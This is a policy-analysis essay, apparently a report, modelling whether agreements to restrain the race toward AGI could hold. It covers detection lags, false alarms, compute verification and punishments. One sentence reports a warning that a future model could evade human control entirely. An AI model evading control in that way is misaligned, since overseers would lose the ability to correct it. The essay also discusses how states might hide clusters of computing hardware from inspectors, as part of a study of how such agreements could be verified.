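A country that breaks the agreement races alone for one round. If AGI arrives in that round, which has probability 1 − p, the country gets R + G − c, where G is the value of a head start. If AGI doesn't arrive, the country gets F and then the value of permanent mutual racing. Its expected total is

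R − c + [p/(1 − p)]D + (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

Restraint is worth more than this if

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses when mutual restraint gives way to permanent racing. The right side is what it gains from one round of racing while its rival holds back. The table uses G = 1.2, c = 0.8, C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5.

| p | Average rounds until AGI | Loss from ending mutual restraint | Gain from racing alone for one round | Restraint holds? |
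|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.02 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.01 | 1.14 | No |

The threshold is a p of about 0.39. In the one-shot game these countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because G is larger than c, and only the threat of future racing changes that. If neither country could react to what the other did, racing while the other held back would be better than restraint at every p, because its payoff is 1.5 instead of 1 while the race continues and 0.4 higher when AGI arrives.

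A longer race helps restraint here because the countries earn more in the meantime if both hold back (C) than if both race (D). That may not be true of AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, two firms that advance together both become more profitable, so both gain from moving faster. If D were 1.25 instead of 0.5, restraint would fail at all three values of p in the table. But rivals may spend so much on racing that they cancel out most of each other's gains, which would keep D low. RAND's model can't show which is true of AI, because C and D are assumptions.

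Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that their model keeps p fixed whatever the countries do. A crash program would presumably bring AGI sooner. If cheating cut p from 0.9 to 0.3 for one round, the expected gain from the head start would rise from 0.12 to 0.84, because the race would probably end before the rival could respond. But cheating would also cut short the interim returns from mutual restraint, so a country that valued those returns highly might be less tempted to cheat.

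### Does AI competition have a final round?

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive implies that AI competition has a final round. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the broader view that, beyond some point, the leader could keep or extend its lead indefinitely. If so, an agreement that relied on future punishment would fail when it mattered most. Tan expects that verifying AGI research would slow the race during development but destabilize the final "breakout" stage.

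The belief that there will be a final round can alone undermine restraint. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners on safety. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the most detailed recent case that rivals will compete over many rounds. They argue that military AI has no finish line because capabilities keep accumulating and rivals keep copying them. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies also train their models on the outputs of rival models. Anthropic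 documented such campaigns by three Chinese developers, which involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They think those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that is hard to copy, whereas AI knowledge spreads through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

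Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) questions whether a single lead would be enough to end the race for good. It describes separate contests over models, computing power, global standards and the use of AI in robots and factories. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, but China could still lead in applying AI to machines and in spreading cheaper models abroad. If each country led in some of these areas, both would have something to lose if cooperation broke down.

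Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead has to be large to be decisive. Very advanced AI might let a country dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but not a rival whose systems were one step behind. In that case, the race would end only if the leader got several steps ahead before anyone caught up.

A rival that catches up in four months, as DeepSeek did, can keep a race going if the leader needs years to turn its lead into dominance. Four months is too slow in the takeoff scenario that Gan modeled, where the second half of the progress toward superhuman AI takes only three months. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and followers to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But past returns are weak evidence of what returns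 will be once AI does most of the research, and a temporary lead could end the race if the leader used it to disable its rival.

Arbel and Tokson regard that as a war of domination, not as winning a race in any normal sense. The distinction matters for policy, but either way the loser could no longer punish the winner. They also concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", but answer that deploying it before anyone knows how to align it would be extraordinarily reckless. That is a reason to think c is large, which could make the final round a stag hunt, but not a reason to expect another round afterwards. The case for many rounds is therefore strong for the models companies sell today and much weaker for superintelligence.

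### What short timelines change

If AGI is close, a cheater has less future cooperation to lose and a better chance of being ahead when the race ends. Several prominent forecasters think it may be close. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a breakthrough perhaps two years away could produce a model that evades human control entirely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says superintelligence is probably only a few years away.

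How much this matters depends on how quickly the parties can respond to each other, which sets the length of a round. Suppose AGI is two years away on average. With yearly rounds, p is 0.5, and restraint barely holds in the RAND example because cheating causes a loss of 1.3 and a gain of 1.1. With three-month rounds, p is 0.875. Once the interim returns are divided by four to fit the shorter rounds, cheating causes a loss of 1.68 and a gain of only 0.37. If AGI is four months away on average, restraint fails even with three-month rounds, because the gain of 0.96 exceeds the loss of 0.84.

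Restraint also depends on how the countries expect p to change. Suppose p is 0.9 now, but both know that it will drop to 0.3 in round ten and stay there. They will race from round ten on whatever happens, so neither can deter the other from racing in round nine by threatening to race later. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. If the drop instead has a 20% chance of happening after each round, restraint holds until the drop occurs. A widely shared forecast of when AGI will arrive could therefore damage an agreement more than a vague expectation that it is coming.

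An agreement that slows progress lengthens the race, which can make the agreement more stable. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first principle of a deal between the United States and China should be to "buy time". In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends but doesn't predict, such a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. With yearly rounds and the RAND example's numbers, extending the average wait from 4 years to 14 raises a cheater's loss from 2.3 to 7.3, while the gain stays at about 1. Kokotajlo also thinks that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. But if the deal left both countries with the chips and knowledge for a crash program, a cheater could still end the race sooner, perhaps before the other side noticed.

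## How quickly must cheating be detected?

The grim-trigger threshold assumes that company A notices cheating within one period. Suppose instead that company B can race for L periods before A finds out. B gets T in each of those periods and P in every later one, which is worth [T − δ^L × (T − P)]/(1 − δ) in total. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), so B does at least as well by holding back if

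δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. If a period is a month and δ is 0.95, restraint survives a detection lag of up to about 13.5 months. If δ is 0.90, the limit is about 6.6 months. A larger safety handicap shortens both limits. With T = 9, they are 5.6 and 2.7 months.

These limits apply when B knows exactly how long it can hide. Suppose A instead has the same chance of discovering the cheating each month. If δ is 0.95, a 5.3% chance each month is enough to deter B, although discovery then takes 19 months on average. Uncertainty about the timing helps A because B discounts the future, so discovery a few months earlier than average hurts B more than discovery the same number of months later helps it.

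Cheating must be detected sooner if the race might end before anyone notices it. In the RAND example with three-month rounds, mutual restraint holds with a detection lag of up to 18 months if AGI is two years away on average, nine months if it is one year away, and three months if it is six months away. These limits are shorter if a lead compounds, because the last months of undetected racing are then worth the most.

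### The cost of false alarms

Monitors can also accuse an innocent party. If a rival suddenly releases a much better model, it may have trained the model in secret or just had a good idea. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Members of a cartel can't see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats but also when demand is weak. The cartel can survive if its members respond to any very low price by competing for a while. Price wars then break out even though nobody has cheated. The members know this, but cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

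The same thing makes AI agreements less beneficial. Suppose δ is 0.95, the payoffs are again 5, 3 and 1, and any alarm permanently ends the agreement.

| Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of catching a cheater each month needed to deter | Share of the gain from cooperation lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 2% | 9.3% | 28% |
| 5% | 15.3% | 49% |

Temporary punishments waste less than permanent ones. If monitors have a 30% chance of catching a cheater each month and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, six months of racing after each alarm is enough to deter cheating, and the parties lose only about 20% of the gain. But six months of racing might end an AI race for good, whereas a cartel can recover from a six-month price war. The parties could also investigate each alarm before reacting, which would reduce false alarms but delay their response to real ones.

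### Capabilities hidden until deployment

AI companies can already hide much of their progress, because outsiders usually see a model only when its developer releases it. Fudenberg and Koh extend their pacing model by assuming that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time and only then bring in profits and create risk. In the earlier example, safety research advances at 60% of a firm's top speed. With a one-year lag, a firm that breaks away gains a lead of almost five months of full-speed development, which it keeps even if its rival then races too.

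How much secrecy the firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous a race would be. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to that example, assuming a constant risk of disaster during a race and a discount rate of 30% a year.

| Annual risk of disaster while racing | Longest hidden lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | None |
| 9% | 6 months |
| 10% | 1 year |
| 12% | 2 years |
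| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

So secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to support pacing. The model probably overestimates how long detection can take before pacing fails, because it assumes a hidden system has no effect until its developer deploys it. Real companies use their internal systems to help build the next ones.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the detection lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. Anthropic has promised evaluators such access, but this access would reassure rivals only if the evaluators could share their findings with them.

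In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped racing. If firms learn this too slowly, the one that stops first falls behind for too long, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Above a certain speed, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, at least in their simplest examples. Each firm may still keep racing in the hope that the other stops first, but the expected delay shrinks toward zero as firms learn faster.

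Faster news can also make an agreement less stable if the firms barely trust each other. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the firms can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive. With faster news, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay is below about seven months. The example assumes an extreme risk of disaster, so the exact delays mean little, but it shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could weaken an agreement.

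### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring two countries would need to sustain a pause, and whether they would be willing to pay for it. The follower is six months behind the leader. If both agree to pause and the follower secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

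If both kinds of progress had constant rates, the catch-up time would be

ln(1 + u)/k,

where k is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops. With k = 13.3% and u = 3.9, this gives about 12 months.

The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. In Gan's main example, the restart time is zero, so the window starts at 12 months. The example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

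The countries choose a monitoring intensity, m, the average number of findings per month that the monitors would make if a country were cheating. The chance of catching a cheater within the window is 1 − exp(−mw). After catching a cheater, the other country restarts (Gan checks separately that it would want to), and both race.

Gan builds the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the future is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly unless only one of them races. The chance of disaster is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In the report's notation, the payoffs before monitoring costs are:

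- R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if the other catches it in time and 3.2 if not, so it prefers to comply if the chance of being caught is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.7/2.2, about 32%. The same fraction is on the right side of the detection-lag condition, where it limits how long a cheater can go undetected.

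The monitoring needed for deterrence is

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Findings come at random times, so at this rate about a third of cheaters would be caught within the window.

The countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. It reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is otherwise worth 1.5 more than racing, so they will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. This is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterring cheating takes more monitoring than they will accept.

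At the deterrence threshold, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Deterrence works only if governments weigh the payoffs as Gan assumes, and a government that underestimates the danger or overestimates its chance of escaping detection might cheat. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10% at the start of the pause would require an m of 0.192, about 3.5 times the highest level the countries are willing to fund. Even if they spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, they would have only a 49% chance of catching a cheater in time.

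### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Both countries keep adding chips while they pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later has more computing power to close the same gap.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Average time to a finding (months) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
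|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the countries will pay for enough monitoring at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries stop supporting the agreement, even though neither has cheated and the gap between them hasn't changed. A detection standard that is adequate at the start can also become too slow. If the follower starts cheating in month 12, it will catch up in 8.61 months, so detecting the cheating after ten months is too late.

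Gan varies several of the assumptions, and the date moves a lot.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement has support |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
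| Equal countries, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Equal countries, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

The example applies only until month 31.8. After that, a cheater could not catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36.

Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time to respond to cheating. A follower with the leader's computing power relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive.

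Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, and month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That is half of Gan's catch-up time and below the critical 6.89 months, so with this estimate and Gan's other numbers, the agreement could never start.

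Gan's payoffs assume milder risks than the takeoff scenario behind the model. With the scenario's own risks, the agreement has support only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be too dangerous to be a credible threat.

Gan also treats the moment the follower passes the leader's frozen position as decisive. But in the simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36-month pause still reaches superhuman AI first, at month 39.6. If what matters is reaching superhuman AI first, the follower's breakout fails even when nobody detects it. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make monitoring less valuable.

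The clock seems more robust than the date, but it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the countries keep adding chips. A pause that also froze their stocks of chips would stop the clock. The second is that a cheater can secretly use all the computing power its normal program would have had, which data center inspectors ought to be able to prevent. If it could use only a tenth of that, the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 20 under the constant-rate formula.

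### What inspectors can find

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that most verification proposals focus on computing power because frontier AI requires it and large amounts of it are detectable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this verification into tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

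Monitoring known data centers is also fairly manageable. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it matches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds tamper-evident cameras and checks for hidden rooms. If doubts remained, a country could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

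According to Rodriguez and Cox, the verification hardware would initially cost billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperation. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than in Gan's example, although that example leaves out the risk that inspections could expose secrets.

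Hidden chips are the hardest part of detecting cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show where it is.

Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power). Data centers this large need big cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. An image classifier found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

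The next table shows how long clusters of these sizes would need to break a limit on training. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs of more than 10^24 operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10^27. The times are for chips that each run at 40% of an H100's peak speed.

| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Chance of finding it |
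|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Good, but it could stay hidden |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Good unless its owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 79 years | Poor |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years | Very poor |

With the stricter limit, inspectors have to find a large cluster before anyone switches it on, because the cluster could exceed the limit within days. This is one reason to restrict hardware as well as training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But a country could break the limit without achieving a breakout, since a model trained with 10^24 operations may be well behind the frontier. The others could then still have time to respond.

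### How long discovery might take

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of cluster that inspectors could find, but not how many months finding it would take. Simple assumptions give a rough estimate of that time.

One estimate is that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Suppose inspectors visit 50 sites a month at random and always recognize a secret project. If the project could be in any of 1,325 large data centers, they would take a little over two years on average to find it. That would be fast enough to deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause but not at month 18. If the project could be in any of 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, they would take 50 years on average.

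People who know about a secret project may expose it sooner than inspections would. If 100 people know and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the first report comes after about a year on average. Combined with inspections of large sites, this gives a 77% chance of discovery within 12 months, well above the 32% needed in Gan's example. With only ten people, the first report would take about ten years on average. The 1% is a guess, and a government that chose its staff carefully and threatened their families might greatly reduce it.

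*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that spies, whistleblowers and interviews could be ready for use in less than a year, but that monitoring power grids may not reveal a secret project. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, and some naval reactors generate more than that, so the project might not need the grid.

A cheater could try to avoid detection by spreading its chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that the cheater would then need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and somebody would probably reveal the project. The cheater would also have to keep its chips out of the initial count. This argument is strong for very large networks but weaker for a project that needs only a few thousand chips.

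These estimates concern a project that has to assemble its own chips. *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposal, mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. At the speed assumed in the table, that many chips could perform 10^27 operations in under three weeks. If the estimate is right, counting chips at the start of an agreement matters at least as much as searching for data centers later.

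### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could do some of the monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had been used for or block forbidden work.

The countries would first have to trust the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing them jointly, or using one from each side and shutting the chip down if the two disagree. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they took apart one chip in every thousand and a country had tampered with 1,000 chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with.

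Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate how fast detection has to be. Mutual restraint is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. If an open race has a 10% chance of disaster, cheating pays only if the cheater's chance of winning without a disaster is high enough that

1.5 × 0.9 × (chance of winning) > 1.

Cheating would then be worthwhile only with at least a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection would keep the chance closer to 50%, too low to justify cheating. But if winning were worth 2, a 56% chance would be enough, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than the model implies.

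If chips block forbidden work, a country that found a way around the block could race while its rival's chips were still blocked. With chips that only report forbidden work, the rival could respond at once, but both sides would have a large stock of unrestricted computing power and could start a very fast race.

### Where algorithmic progress escapes

Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power, so a fixed limit on training becomes looser over time. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Satellites would probably miss a project of that last size, and more efficient chips would reduce its electricity use further. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail, while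 tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should keep working for longer.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This restriction is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a small team can develop a new training method without building anything a satellite could see, and much of its work may look like permitted research.

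*Additional research for Plan A* discusses another response, which is to let declared computing power keep growing while limiting algorithmic progress, because new algorithms can leak to a secret project and new chips in monitored data centers can't. The effect of this growth depends on who can use the new chips. If inspectors can keep them out of a cheater's hands, adding more leaves a hidden project further behind. If a government can seize them and start racing, each new data center shortens the time its rival has to respond, which is why Gan finds that growing computing power makes the agreement fail.

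Secret research can shorten that time as well. A country could spend the pause improving its algorithms and start a forbidden training run only when it was ready to win. Even if inspectors discovered the run on its first day, they might have weeks to respond instead of the months they had planned for.

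## Which punishments would actually be carried out?

Detection deters defection only if the other parties would respond, and responding usually hurts them too. Suppose companies A and B have the payoffs of the Chicken example: 4 each for mutual restraint, 6 for racing alone, 0 for restraint alone and −1 each for mutual racing. A announces that it will race if B does. If B believes this, it expects −1 from racing and 4 from holding back, so it holds back. Neither company gains by changing its plan alone, so these plans are an equilibrium.

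But suppose B races anyway. A now gets −1 if it carries out its threat and 0 if it lets the defection pass, so A lets it pass. B can predict this, so it races and gets 6.

Game theorists rule out empty threats like this with a stricter condition called subgame perfection. Each player's plan must be its best choice from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. A's threat fails this test. It would pass in the prisoner's dilemma example, where A gets 2 if both race and 0 if only A holds back, so A would rather race if B does.

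### The temptation to forgive

A threat can pass this test and still fail if the two sides can talk after a defection. In the repeated game with payoffs of 5 (T), 3 (R), 1 (P) and 0 (S) and a discount factor of 0.8, grim trigger makes cheating worth 9 and restraint worth 15. But once B has cheated, racing forever would give each company only 5, while returning to mutual restraint would give each 15, so both would gain by dropping the punishment. If B expects to be forgiven, cheating is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, which is more than the 15 from restraint, so B cheats.

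One solution is a punishment that benefits the punisher. Suppose B must hold back for one period while A races, and then both return to restraint. A gets 5 in that period, so it has no reason to forgive B early. B gets nothing, but accepts because refusing would only postpone the penalty. Cheating is now worth 5 + 0 + 0.64 × 15 = 14.6, slightly less than the 15 from restraint.

In an AI agreement, this would mean that a cheater stops work while the others catch up. That might suit two companies a few months apart. It works less well if the forbidden work is dangerous, because the others would have to do it too in order to catch up. A cheater on the verge of a decisive lead also has no reason to accept this punishment.

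### Punishing before it is too late

A nuclear attacker has to fear the weapons that survive its attack. Tan shows how much difference this makes. In a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D]/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the loss from retaliation and I is the cost of striking. With I = 1 and D = 100, victory has to be worth more than 26 if π is 80%, and more than 910 if π is 10%. In Tan's AGI race, the corresponding figure for a country that expects its rival to deploy is only 1.25. The loser has nothing left to retaliate with, so any punishment has to take effect before the breakout.

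MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the defector worse off even if the project succeeds. Denial matters more against breakout, because a state that expects to dominate its rivals won't expect them to be able to keep punishing it. The table gives rough judgments of how the main responses compare.

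| Response | Cost to the punisher | Speed | Effect on a defector close to breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | Gives up the benefits of restraint and adds danger | Weeks or months to restart | Small unless the punisher can still keep up |
| Denying chips and trade | Lost sales, and probably counter-sanctions | Quick to order, slow to hurt | Small, because its existing chips still work |
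| Fines or loss of market access | Low for fines, higher for bans on useful products | Months or years if the company goes to court | Small if the prize exceeds the business at risk |
| Sabotage | Risk of retaliation | Hours to weeks if prepared in advance | Possibly large, but temporary |
| Military force | Risk of war | Hours or days | Large if the targets are few and known |

### Resuming the race

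The simplest punishment is to stop holding back. Gan works out when a country that has caught its rival cheating would really do this. Racing recovers a share of control over the future, but it costs money and makes a disaster more likely. The country restarts if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

On the left, Z is the value of full control, χ is the share a country can expect if both race, and 1 − p₂ is the chance of surviving that race. On the right, c − d is the extra cost of developing AI instead of pausing. The last term is the added risk of disaster when two countries race instead of one, multiplied by Y, the value of survival apart from control.

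In Gan's main example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is credible, though by a modest margin. A country gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by leaving the defection unpunished, both far below the 2.5 it got from mutual restraint.

The threat is not credible under the higher risks of the takeoff scenario behind the model, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. The left side falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost alone. A country would then rather let its rival go ahead than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible from month 6.1, so an agreement could be weakest at the start.

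A less dangerous technology doesn't necessarily help. Gan also tries a version in which a race has a 28% chance of disaster. The threat to restart the race is then credible from the first day, but the pause prevents less harm, so the countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 5.3.

### When fear protects the cheater

The danger of AI discourages countries from defecting, but it also discourages them from retaliating against a defector by racing too. Which effect is stronger depends on how much danger each racer adds. In Gan's main example, with the other numbers unchanged, a country no longer gains by racing alone if that has more than a 34% chance of causing disaster. Its rival no longer gains by retaliating if a race between the two has more than a 53% chance of causing disaster. If the risks are 20% with one racer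 and 60% with two, a country gains by defecting and its rival prefers not to retaliate.

This problem doesn't arise in RAND's one-shot model, because a second racer adds no danger there. In the main example of Roussel and colleagues, a state is tempted to cheat if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6, and its rival finds retaliation worthwhile if the harm is up to 8.9. So whenever cheating is tempting, the threat to race in response is credible, as long as both states see the same danger.

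A state that threatens to race if its rival cheats may not carry out the threat. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm, and one state puts the risk at 1% while the other puts it at 15%. The first would break a mutual pause, and the second would be too afraid of a catastrophe to race in response. If the first state knows this, it can cheat with less risk of retaliation. The governments and companies that most want an agreement may therefore be the least able to enforce it by threatening to race.

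Responding by racing can also be too slow. In the short races that Han and colleagues study, tit-for-tat does not reduce unsafe development. A developer that follows it falls behind in the first round, never catches up, and loses the whole prize. This case is extreme, but it is close to what people fear from a breakout.

### Chips, trade and fines

Denying a defector chips is a more credible punishment than most economic penalties because it also slows a rival of the country imposing it. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement includes export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, along with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

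But a defector denied new chips can still use the ones it has. In Gan's simulations, a follower that secretly advances while the leader pauses needs 12 months to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity extends this to 13.3 months, slowing its own research by a quarter to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it copies the leader to 14.9. Chip denial could matter a great deal over several years, but it does little against a project that is six months from success.

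A threat to cut off trade is also weak when there is little trade to lose. A country that already can't buy advanced chips has little to lose from an embargo, but it would have more to lose if it received chips in return for compliance. However, those chips would also help it race if it cheated, which is an argument for keeping them in monitored data centers.

General sanctions hurt both sides and don't directly slow the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcement, but they think enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps sensitive to small violations. They find few concrete proposals that would meet this standard. It is also hard to combine severe penalties with sensitivity to small violations, since governments may hesitate to wreck their own trade over a training run slightly above the limit.

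Economic penalties can still help by reducing how often inspectors have to succeed. In Gan's example, a country prefers to comply if it has at least a 32% chance of being caught in time. If a caught cheater also suffered a penalty worth F, the necessary chance would be

0.7/(2.2 + F).

A penalty of 1 lowers it to 22%, and a penalty of 2.2 lowers it to 16%. Both figures assume that the other country really imposes the penalty, and that a cheater who succeeds escapes it.

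Fines do little harm to the punisher. A government can collect them without taking any risk with AI. It can also ban a company's products, though this hurts customers. But a fine has to be large compared with the prize to deter a developer. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a developer that races alone earns 2.4 per round for about 67 rounds, or about 160 in total, and then wins a prize of 10,000. Taking away its income in every round would hardly affect its decision. Han and colleagues find that their results for short races stay the same if unsafe developers have some chance of being caught and losing that round's payoff.

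A government may also forgive its own companies. If a company that breaks the rules is ahead of foreign rivals, the country could lose its lead by stopping it. A fine that leaves the forbidden model in use is easier to impose, but the company may just pay it and keep breaking the agreement.

### Penalties and rewards among developers

Developers could instead punish a racer by slowing it down. In Han and colleagues' model, careful developers do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate. This takes effort, so it slows them down too. Let s be a racer's speed, with careful developers moving at speed 1, and let k be the speed that both the racer and the punisher lose. In a long enough race for a large prize, punishers do better than racers in a mixed population if a racer's risk of disaster is above roughly

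1 − 1/(3s − 2k).

The table gives this threshold for a racer that moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful developer.

| Speed that each side loses | Risk above which punishers do better than racers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

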